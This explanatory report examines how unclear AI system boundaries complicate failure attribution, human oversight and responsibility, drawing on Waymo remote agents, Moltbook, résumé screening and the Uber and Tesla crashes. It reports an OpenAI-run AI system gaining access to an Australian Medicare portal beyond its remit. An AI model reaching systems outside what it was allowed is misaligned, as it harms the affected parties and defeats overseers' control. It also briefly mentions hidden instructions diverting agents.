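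*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether missing records make failures hard to attribute. The Who&When logs record each agent's outputs but not all of its inputs, and Chen and colleagues judge that this makes at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 new failures with full inputs, prompts and settings. With outputs alone, their main method found the step that caused the failure in 17% of cases. Full records raised this to 30%, and being able to rerun the system from a chosen step raised it to 33%.

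So better records helped a lot, but the method still missed about two steps in three. A stronger model might have found those steps in the same records, so this doesn't prove that the records lacked the answer. Evidence from human experts is more troubling for the reply. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three experts the complete traces of 289 runs and asked each to mark every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one example, the experts disagreed because they had different ideas of a good strategy. One thought the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepted their decision to start by writing code.

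Annotators tend to disagree more when asked for every faulty step than when asked for one. Chen and colleagues' annotators each chose one step, and their first answers agreed moderately well (0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But that agreement depended on a shared rule about what to look for, and researchers use different rules. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and another agent, whose job is to check facts, fails to catch it, they attribute the failure to the checker. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the agent that invented the fact is responsible because its mistake came first.

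If Ines deserved an interview, one rule points to the screener and the other to the recruiter who approved her rejection without reading it. The two analysts could reach these different answers from the same complete records.

Some failures result from several errors combined, and no single correction would rescue the run. For these failures, *DCFA* (2026) picks the correction that would reduce the failure most, which gives a developer somewhere to start but leaves out the other errors. Errors also occur in runs that succeed. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found them in 6.3% of the segments of successful runs, compared with 17.4% of the segments of failed ones. A developer who finds an error in a log therefore still has to show that it affected the outcome.

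### Sociotechnical envelopment

If an organisation can't fully explain a model, it may still be able to arrange the work around the model so that it can explain its own decisions. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) studies how the Danish Business Authority did this. The authority, a government agency with about 700 staff, maintains Denmark's online business register and checks companies' documents for mistakes and fraud. The researchers interviewed its staff between 2018 and 2020 and examined eight machine-learning projects.

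The idea of enveloping comes from robotics. A robot arm's work envelope is the space it can reach. Factories mark this space on the floor and keep people out of it, so the robot doesn't need to detect them. Enveloping an AI model likewise means limiting its inputs, tasks and setting until it is used only in situations it can handle. Asatiani and colleagues call the process sociotechnical because case workers, data scientists and managers negotiated the limits and had to maintain them.

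One of the authority's models checked whether documents had signatures. An outside tester gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, and the model classified it as a signed document. The authority then added a filter that rejects anything that isn't a picture of a paper document. For software that read identity documents, its staff rotated photographs until the results became more reliable. The authority also refused to use models that keep learning while in service. Instead, its data scientists retrained models at chosen times, after discussing the models' performance with the case workers.

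The authority also limited how the models' outputs could be used. A case worker verified every decision that a customer-facing model suggested. For some models, case workers could also adjust the threshold for flagging a case, or switch the model off if its output wasn't useful to them. The authority preferred several small, loosely coupled systems to a single large one, so that a fault in one system was less likely to spread.

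These limits let the authority use a neural network to look for signatures, although nobody could explain in detail how it reached a result. If a company asks why its document failed, a case worker can check the page and explain the authority's decision by saying that the signature is missing, without explaining the model's output.

This works because checking a signature takes a few seconds. Nobody can check a rank of 57th by looking at an application, because no mark on the page shows whether it is right. To check it, a recruiter would have to read the application and form her own judgement, which is much of the work the screener was meant to save.

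Envelopment also requires control over the model. The authority employed its own data scientists and decided when to retrain, but the employer buys its screener from a vendor that can replace it overnight. The employer could still envelop the output, for example by changing the approval check so that a recruiter can't approve a rejection until she has opened the file. That would make it much clearer who took part in the decision, though she might open the file without reading it.

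The limits also need revising as the world changes. One of the authority's case workers recalled a period when many bakeries committed fraud. Searching for bakeries later stopped making sense because the businesses involved had moved on to flowers or computers. Keeping up takes regular work from people who know the subject, and an organisation that uses AI to save staff time may be reluctant to pay for it.

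The evidence for envelopment comes mainly from interviews at one public body. Asatiani and colleagues didn't compare error rates before and after the limits took effect, and they say they couldn't examine long-term effects. They also advise organisations to look hard for an interpretable model before enveloping one that people can't interpret, because an interpretable model is often accurate enough.

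Checking decisions one at a time can also miss a pattern of outcomes. Asatiani and colleagues mention a hiring system that consistently finds suitable candidates while discriminating against a group of equally qualified ones. On the platform, a recruiter could carefully read the top forty files and find every candidate qualified. She would still miss the four people with career gaps, lower on the list, whom she would have interviewed if she had read their files.

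## People inside the system and the limits of human oversight

The recruiter who reads the top forty files is supposed to catch the screener's mistakes, but the screener selects which forty files she reads. She is part of the system she oversees, and whether she can do both jobs depends on her role within it.

### Four roles

Kroes and colleagues distinguish four roles. A person may perform a sub-function, a task the system needs in order to work, as a pilot does, or use the system for their own purpose, as a passenger does. The third role covers people who design the system and people who set norms for designers. The fourth covers people who perform a sub-function and also redesign the system from within.

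Performing a sub-function differs from using the system in that a machine could take it over. An autopilot can replace a pilot, but Kroes and colleagues think it absurd to replace the passengers with "auto-passengers", since passengers are the reason for the flight. On the recruitment platform, reading files is a sub-function, and the screener took over part of it in the autumn. A department head who needs an accountant by January is a user, and no software could take over her role, because the need is hers.

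A designer usually moves a system's boundary through a decision that somebody can date and record. People inside the system can change it without such a decision, by doing their own part of the work differently, and this makes the boundary dynamic. The recruiters changed the system this way when they stopped at the fortieth file, and nobody outside the team had to approve it.

On this account, oversight is itself a sub-function of the system. Kroes and colleagues draw on Thomas Hughes, a historian of large technical systems, who observed that people often complete the feedback loop between a system's performance and its goal by correcting its failures. An overseer is therefore part of the system she oversees and, like anyone else in it, can change how she does her job.

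*Human-artificial interaction in the age of agentic AI* (Borghoff et al., 2025) examines how closely people and machines are joined. In a multi-agent system, people and AI agents stay distinct and interact through defined interfaces. A "Centaurian" system merges them into one decision-maker, and the boundary between them becomes permeable.

One system can switch between the two. Borghoff and colleagues describe a company whose AI handles routine tasks alone and works closely with human experts on complex decisions. By December the platform's screener similarly deals with low-ranked applicants alone, but a recruiter reads each of the top forty files already knowing its rank, and it would be hard to say how much of her verdict is her own.

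Borghoff and colleagues hope to keep even merged systems open to audit. They model the hand-offs with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place when set conditions hold. The diagrams can show that a rejection needs a recruiter's approval, but not whether she added any judgement of her own, which matters most for oversight.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless cars automate the task of driving, but the companies that run them keep people on duty to help the cars. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff can only give information or advice, and that a truck acts on that input only when it finds a safe way to do so. Tesla's staff can also drive a car directly, as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

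Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote agents (human staff, not AI agents) on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. They answer questions from the cars rather than watching them. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car sends a question when it meets something ambiguous, and an agent usually answers within seconds and then waits for the next car. The car keeps driving while it waits and mostly resolves the question before the answer arrives.

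The fleet has since grown. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that federal recall filings from late 2026 cover 4,488 vehicles. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would serve about 64 cars, but the company may have hired more.

The February figures imply an upper limit on the human attention an average ride receives. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week (70 × 168). Waymo gave over 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride could get at most about 106 seconds. The true figure is lower because agents also wait for requests and deal with collisions. Within that limit, agents could be answering ten short questions on every ride or one question on every hundredth ride. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth without knowing how often agents help, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, says that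 all seven companies it asked refused to disclose this.

It is therefore hard to say how much the agents are part of the system. Waymo says that a car that loses contact with them can still drive safely to somewhere it can pull over, so avoiding a crash shouldn't depend on them. The taxi service probably does depend on them, since few people would pay for a car that pulls over at every confusing junction.

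The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a human agent in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The agent replied "No". The car acted on this answer and passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

The companies had all assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This one didn't, and the assurance is doubtful in general because a car can reject a wrong answer only if its own evidence is more reliable than the answer. It may have asked for help because that evidence was unclear, so the safeguard is weakest when the car most needs help. Markey asks in his report whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated images. The answers aren't known, but the agent's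 location rules out overseas staffing as the cause.

Remote agents do more than answer questions. The NTSB found that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Agents also contribute to redesign, though less freely than the recruiters, because the company decides what to change. Aurora records its agents' sessions and uses the recordings to improve its product, so an answer today may remove the need for a similar question next year.

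Agents' working conditions can also change quickly. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped using freeways in May, returned to them in July and stopped again in November, after California barred its cars from the state's freeways. After the November stop, an agent's experience with freeway questions in October was of little use, and a study of her work in October would no longer have described her job accurately.

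### Who was posting on Moltbook?

People help Waymo's vehicles, which are supposed to act alone, but on Moltbook it was hard to tell whether machines were acting alone. The site, a forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its accounts had founded a religion based on crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity, and many observers took this as a sign of emerging machine intelligence.

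Moltbook's members look like the auto-passengers that Kroes and colleagues thought absurd, since software agents post and comment where people normally would. But people wanted the agents to be there. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that human operators write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An operator thus designs the agent, uses it, and can redesign it at any time by editing a file.

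She could also do the posting herself. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts ran Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists who found that people could post directly as any agent. Yet *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that its researchers didn't check whether every account was non-human, though the busiest account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes, which suggests automation.

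Li tried to separate the two kinds of activity by their timing. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person who prompts it whenever she likes should disturb the rhythm. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation,

(standard deviation of the gaps between posts) ÷ (average gap).

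If an account's gaps are 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4 hours, the average is 4 hours and the coefficient is about 0.16. Gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1, 17 and 1 hours have the same average but a coefficient of about 1.6. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced:

| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
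| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These shares cover the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, fewer than one in five of the agents in the data. Li also looked for the origins of six viral phenomena and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, the platform's design had encouraged another, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

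Li checked the method using a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, well above the share in the whole sample. This is good evidence that irregular accounts had more attentive operators, but weaker evidence that those operators dictated the posts, because autonomous agents also had to be reconnected and an attentive owner would do that sooner.

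Two other possible signs of human influence, promotional language and the characteristics of the owner's Twitter account, showed no significant association with timing. Li concludes that they measure different things. That may be right, but the same result would be expected if timing were a poor measure of human influence. The autonomous share also rose from 9.2% at the peak before the shutdown to 47.9% in a burst after it, so a single percentage cannot describe the site over time.

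A more basic problem is that timing can only suggest whether someone prompted a post. If an operator tells her agent to preach about crustaceans and then leaves it running, its posts will look regular even though her instructions shaped them. Li's method can find human intervention that an outsider would otherwise miss, but it can't establish that the remaining posts are free of human influence. A different test would be to change one line in the agent's file and see whether its posts change.

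### Can a component oversee the system?

Oversight seems to require someone outside the system, because finding a mistake means comparing the system's output with a standard that didn't come from it. The recruiter gets her files, their order and much of her first impression from the screener. If these also shape her standard, she may be repeating the screener's judgement while thinking she is checking it.

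A person who is part of an AI system can still act as a check on it, just as a smoke alarm is part of a building and can detect fires in it. To be useful, she needs to notice some of the machine's mistakes, which she can do if she has information the machine lacks or makes different mistakes. She also needs to know when to trust her own judgment over the machine's output.

Suppose the screener gives the right yes or no for 95% of applicants, a recruiter reading alone is right for 85%, and their mistakes are independent. The two disagree when only one of them is right:

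- the screener is right and the recruiter wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of cases;
- the recruiter is right and the screener wrong in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25% of cases.

When they disagree, the screener is therefore right about 77% of the time. If the recruiter can't tell which disagreements are the screener's mistakes, she will make the fewest errors by always deferring to it. Deferring is then sensible in each case, but it makes her oversight worthless because she corrects none of the screener's mistakes, and 5% of the decisions are still wrong.

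Better models also make checking less rewarding. If each file takes five minutes to check and the model has a 5% error rate, a reviewer has to read for an average of 100 minutes to reach each mistake. At a 1% error rate, that rises to more than eight hours, and few people stay alert that long when there is so little to find.

Recent experiments suggest that people defer to AI, often when they shouldn't. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Many of them could choose to consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right. In the first of three experiments, access to the assistant raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback didn't remove the pattern.

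In the experiment closest to the recruitment platform, Wilson and colleagues' *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no racial group, they chose candidates of different groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, in up to 90% of cases. But the candidates were similarly qualified, so a recommendation could act as a tie-breaker. People might resist more if the AI preferred someone plainly worse.

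Expertise and training may not be enough for people to catch an AI system's errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half received language model advice that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half received advice without those errors. Diagnostic scores averaged 73.3% in the first group and 84.9% in the second. Since both groups had AI advice, the trial doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone. Part of the gap may exist because the first group lacked helpful advice in those three cases, rather than because the errors misled them.

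Using AI may also weaken an overseer's ability to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, an employer that switches off its AI screener can't count on its recruiters to assess applicants as well as they did before it was introduced.

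In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that such policies make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, because having a person present reassures people and allows the blame to fall on the nearest operator. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

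Green's demand for evidence is more useful than a general distrust of human reviewers, because some outputs, such as those of the Danish signature model, are far easier to check than others. In Austin, the car's question was sensible but the person answered it wrongly, so deferring more to the human reviewer made things worse.

### Meaningful human control

The main reply to these problems still aims for human control but no longer requires somebody to watch each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set it out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of a debate about autonomous weapons. Kudina and van de Poel describe how later work applied the paper's two conditions for human control to automated driving.

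Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. For example, if a car's passenger has a good reason to stop, or a town has a good reason to protect children near schools, the car's behaviour should reflect it. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

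Under this theory, the overseer no longer has to stand apart from the system. A well-designed system can meet both conditions while nobody is watching, but a recruiter does not bring the platform under meaningful control just by clicking "approve" on every rejection. The theory thus explains what is wrong with the oversight Green criticised, in which a person is present but makes no difference.

It is less clear how the theory copes with a system that changes. On the recruitment platform, the conditions might fare like this:

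| | May | December |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | A recruiter who thinks that illness excuses a career gap can act on this for every applicant | Her view of career gaps matters only for the top forty |
| Tracing | The head of recruitment knows that a person reads every file and accepts responsibility for the results | She still believes this, but it is false |

Nobody decided to give up control between May and December. The vendor knows how the new screener ranks files and the recruiters know which files they skip, but tracing requires at least one person who understands how the ranking and the skipping combine. An assessment from May could have been entirely correct and still not apply to Ines's rejection in December.

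Tracking raises a further difficulty. The platform in December does respond to one of the recruiters' reasons, their wish to finish work on time. To say that it responds to the wrong reasons, the employer has to decide whose reasons count and which matter most, which reopens the dispute about what the hiring process is for. The theory doesn't settle that dispute, but people have to state their answer in order to apply it.

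The two conditions work best on a changing system if the employer rechecks them after each change. To check tracking, it could place a strong application with a well-explained gap at rank 60 and see whether anybody reads it. To check tracing, it could ask the head of recruitment to describe what happens to a file at that rank, then compare her description with the log. These checks would have found the problem by October, but the employer would have to suspect a change to run them.

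### The Medicare portal

People outside an organisation usually can't run such checks, even when its AI system affects them. On 18 June 2026, an AI system run by OpenAI gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

The Australian officials responsible for the portal held none of the four roles that Kroes and colleagues describe in OpenAI's system. They hadn't designed it, weren't using it and did no work for it. In June, the system reached their portal, which moved its effective boundary. In August, OpenAI could see that the boundary had moved, and the government received notice in September.

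The two delays call for different remedies. OpenAI couldn't correct the problem until it found it in August, and better monitoring might have helped it do so sooner. Another 10 to 40 days passed before the notice, depending on when in August OpenAI found the problem. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened, but even with better monitoring, the Australian government would have learned nothing until OpenAI chose to pass the information on.

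## Who is responsible when the boundary is unclear

"Responsible" can mean having caused something, deserving blame for it, or owing money because of it, and people arguing about AI often switch between these meanings. For example, an AI system run by OpenAI gained access to the Medicare portal, but that alone doesn't show that somebody at OpenAI deserves blame or that the company owes Australia money.

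### Cause, blame and liability

In *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues separate causal, moral and legal responsibility. Causal responsibility means only that something helped cause an outcome. For example, the employer's advertisement on a new website helped cause Ines's rejection, but nobody would blame the advertisement. Moral responsibility concerns praise and blame. On the usual view, a person is to blame for an outcome if she caused it, knew what it would involve and could reasonably have acted otherwise. Legal responsibility concerns the consequences the law attaches to the outcome, such as damages or a prison sentence.

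Legal and moral responsibility do not always coincide. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for a harm even if it took all reasonable care. A recruiter who ignores an application out of laziness may deserve blame without breaking any law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook the duties that come with a role.

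Those duties concern what people must do in the future, and someone who fails in them can later be blamed. In May the head of recruitment had a duty to make sure that somebody read every file, and by December an applicant could blame her for not doing so. Without that duty, it would be much harder to say what she did wrong.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), a political theorist, described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies it to large organisations in general. The argument runs roughly as follows:

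1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if her acts or omissions helped to cause it and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.
2. In a large organisation, most of the people who contributed can say that they made no difference, didn't know or had no choice.
3. So it is difficult, even in principle, to find anyone who is responsible for the outcome.

Thompson accepts the first premise but thinks that organisations accept the excuses in the second far too easily. One such excuse is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Suppose that any of four recruiters would have approved Ines's rejection. If an act causes an outcome only when the outcome wouldn't have happened without it, the recruiter who clicked "approve" didn't cause the rejection, and none of her colleagues would have caused it in her place. Thompson therefore also counts an act as a cause if it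 would have been necessary when no other sufficient act was present. Without the other three recruiters, the rejection would have needed her click, so she helped to cause it.

Ignorance excuses people only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. A head of recruitment whose team receives twice as many applications and no extra staff should expect the team to skip some files. Thompson thinks that when officials say "I had no choice", they usually mean that they disliked all the options.

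He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Perhaps nobody is responsible for "unfair hiring" at Ines's employer, but somebody decided that recruiters could approve a rejection without opening the file. Often several people are responsible for different parts of the result, even if no single person is responsible for all of it.

After an oil spill or a banking crisis, the damage can still exceed what the individuals involved could reasonably answer for, even when investigators add up all their faults. Thompson proposes giving named people the duty of overseeing an organisation's structure and correcting it, so that everybody knows whom to blame if they fail. He admits that this addresses the problem of many hands by involving more people. The overseers also need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information tends to come from friends inside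 the organisation.

Responsibility can be hard to assign even in a ministry with a fixed staff and a perfect organisation chart. A fuzzy boundary makes this harder because it is unclear whose contributions to examine. When the boundary also changes over time, people can offer the excuse that whoever designed the process left years ago.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996 and described three other barriers to accountability. Developers may treat bugs as unavoidable, people may blame the computer as though it were a moral actor, and companies may own software without being liable for what it does. A single programmer could raise all three of these barriers by writing a faulty screener, calling the fault a bug and disclaiming liability in the licence. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits all four barriers for machine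 learning.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harms by machines that learn. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, extends his argument to AI agents. Its premises are:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires them to be able to predict its behaviour.
2. Neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what a machine will do once it learns and acts by itself.
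3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Matthias thought that society would have to give up these machines or live with the gap.

His version depends on a dynamic boundary, because part of the system has to change after the manufacturer's last chance to inspect it. This excludes a résumé screener with fixed parameters. Krook's version covers more cases. An agent built on a language model may depart from its user's request because of an error, or because a third party has hidden instructions in something it reads. Both can happen when no part of the system has changed, so this version depends on open-ended use being hard to predict.

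The first premise is too strong. The owner of an aggressive dog can predict that it may bite somebody, even though nobody can predict which visitor it will bite. By Thompson's standard, that is enough to make her responsible for leaving the gate open. Similarly, a vendor whose screener retrains itself on an employer's decisions can predict that it may copy any prejudice in them, even without knowing which applicants it will rank low next year. The vendor can also check for that prejudice.

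Johannes Himmelreich makes a related objection in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), arguing that a commander can have enough control over an autonomous weapon to be responsible for the harm it does. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that responsibility is a flexible set of practices, including asking people for their reasons, judging what their conduct shows about them and imposing sanctions. When one practice fails, another may still work, and he thinks some could even extend to machines. On this view, apparent gaps usually arise because people have assigned responsibility badly or haven't looked for it in the right place.

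This reply works well for Ines's case. The recruiters knew they were skipping files, their manager could have looked at the log, and the vendor knew it had changed the ranking. The reply works less well if everybody took reasonable care and nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. The vendor could still explain what happened and repair the screener, but it is hard to see whom an applicant could fairly blame. One could call that a gap in responsibility, although people usually call it an accident when no AI is involved.

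Even if Tigard is right about morality, the law may still have a gap. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, points out that existing rules often require control, foreseeability or wrongful conduct before a person or company has to pay. Under German contract law, as she describes it, a software agent can't itself be liable for a breach. If its operator can show that he broke no obligation of his own, the other party bears the loss. But legal responsibility is a human creation, so legislators could change it to make operators pay regardless of fault. This would compensate the victim without settling whether anyone was to blame. Waltermann would also allow the law to hold an AI system responsible alongside people. That would probably require the thick identity that Arbel and colleagues hope AI-run companies will develop.

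### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries that the wrong person will be. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame in the same way and protect the technology and its makers. Her argument has four steps:

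1. Many people and machines share control of an automated system.
2. The operator has the formal power to intervene but often little practical chance of doing so in time.
3. After an accident, people look for a human who could have intervened, and the operator is the easiest one to find.
4. So the operator tends to receive more blame than her share of control justifies.

Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel led operators to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Early accounts focused on the operators' mistakes.

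The third and fourth steps rely on the system's boundary being fuzzy around the operator. She is partly in charge of the machine and partly one of its components, and she gets blamed because people can describe her as the one in charge. If her only job were to report faults after each shift, few people would expect her to have prevented the accident. A fuzzy boundary doesn't always lead to misplaced blame, because investigators can still look for causes beyond the operator. Elish's case studies show that misplaced blame occurs, but they can't show how common it is. Elish's argument doesn't excuse every operator, because some have plenty of control and use it badly.

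### Two crashes

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. The car's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Uber had also set the car, a Volvo, to turn off its built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

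The NTSB, which investigated the crash, named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its safety drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

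*Benavides v. Tesla* ended differently. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's constant attention. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the SUV.

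Angulo and the Benavides estate settled with McGee for an undisclosed sum and took Tesla to trial. They argued that the car was defective because it let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, did too little to keep them attentive and didn't brake for objects outside its lane. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee had ignored the car's warnings often enough to receive 23 "strikeouts" in three months. Each strikeout disabled Autopilot only until he put the car in park and back into drive.

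Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. It said that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' experts thought different design choices could have prevented it, and one proposed a longer wait after each strikeout.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which left 67% for McGee. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the jury put the compensatory damages at about $129 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's part of them:

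| | Full damages | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | About $329 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla doesn't owe the other 67% of the compensatory damages, about $86 million, and McGee paid the plaintiffs only whatever amount he had agreed to.

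Tesla described its product as one for attentive drivers who follow the instructions, so McGee's recklessness came from outside it. The plaintiffs argued that the product had to cope with inattentive drivers, because Tesla could expect some and had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety. The jury could treat McGee's conduct and the car's design as two causes, and assign each a percentage of the responsibility, without deciding whether the driver was part of the system.

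Assigning percentages of responsibility is a sensible way to handle a fuzzy boundary, because when a party is partly responsible, it is easier to estimate its share than to decide whether it is responsible or not. But the percentages look more exact than they are. No measurement shows that Tesla's share was 33% rather than 40%, and each percentage point is worth about $1.3 million in compensatory damages.

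The division of fault also affects the dispute over punitive damages. Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages, and Tesla wants the courts to count only its own share of the compensatory damages, $42.6 million. The cap would then be about $128 million, which would reduce the punitive award by about $72 million. If the courts counted the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

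Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla in July, as did several business and advocacy groups. Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The plaintiffs answered in September (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict on 9 November 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

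The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) objects that the verdict works as an "innovation tax", because a manufacturer may add no safety features if adding one makes it liable for leaving out others. This is a fair objection to the claim about braking for objects outside the lane, since such braking can also stop a car for hazards that don't exist. It is weaker against the claim about unsuitable roads. Tesla had told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, so the plaintiffs were asking it to enforce its own limit.

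Vasquez fits Elish's description better than McGee does. She had to watch a system that rarely required her to intervene, and her employer had done little about the boredom this was bound to cause, though she still chose to look at her phone. McGee was pressing the accelerator himself. The two outcomes also come from different kinds of law. A criminal court can't assign a defendant 67% of the blame, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury weighed the company's decisions against Vasquez's. These cases suggest that the driver's share of the blame depends partly on whether anyone brings the company to trial. They don't show that juries have become harder on manufacturers.

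### Supply chains

Tesla designed both the car and Autopilot, so the plaintiffs knew which company to sue. Many AI products, however, depend on several firms. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe this arrangement in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). One firm may rent out computing power, another may offer a model as an online service, and a third may build that service into a product for its own customers. Data passes between the firms whenever somebody uses the product. The transcription service behind the platform's video analysis therefore processes every interview, whereas a maker of brake pads has finished its work by the time a car brakes.

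Each firm therefore controls part of the outcome, and few can see far along the chain. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a firm can see its accountability horizon. Suppose the transcription service switches to a cheaper speech model that makes errors when speakers have strong accents, and some good candidates receive low scores as a result. The service knows that it changed models but doesn't know that anyone uses its transcripts to score job applicants. The video-analysis company can see the low scores but not the reason for them, and the employer has never heard of the transcription service.

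This is the problem of many hands, made harder because nobody has authority over the whole supply chain. Inside one organisation, an executive could order the departments to share information, and Thompson's overseers would have somebody to report to. In a supply chain, contracts can require a supplier to announce changes, but each contract binds only the firms that signed it.

Control is also uneven along the chain. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a few large technology companies supply many of these services and can largely set the terms. A small employer may have to answer to applicants for a component it can't inspect, while the company that could fix it has limited its own liability by contract.

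### Agents from several companies

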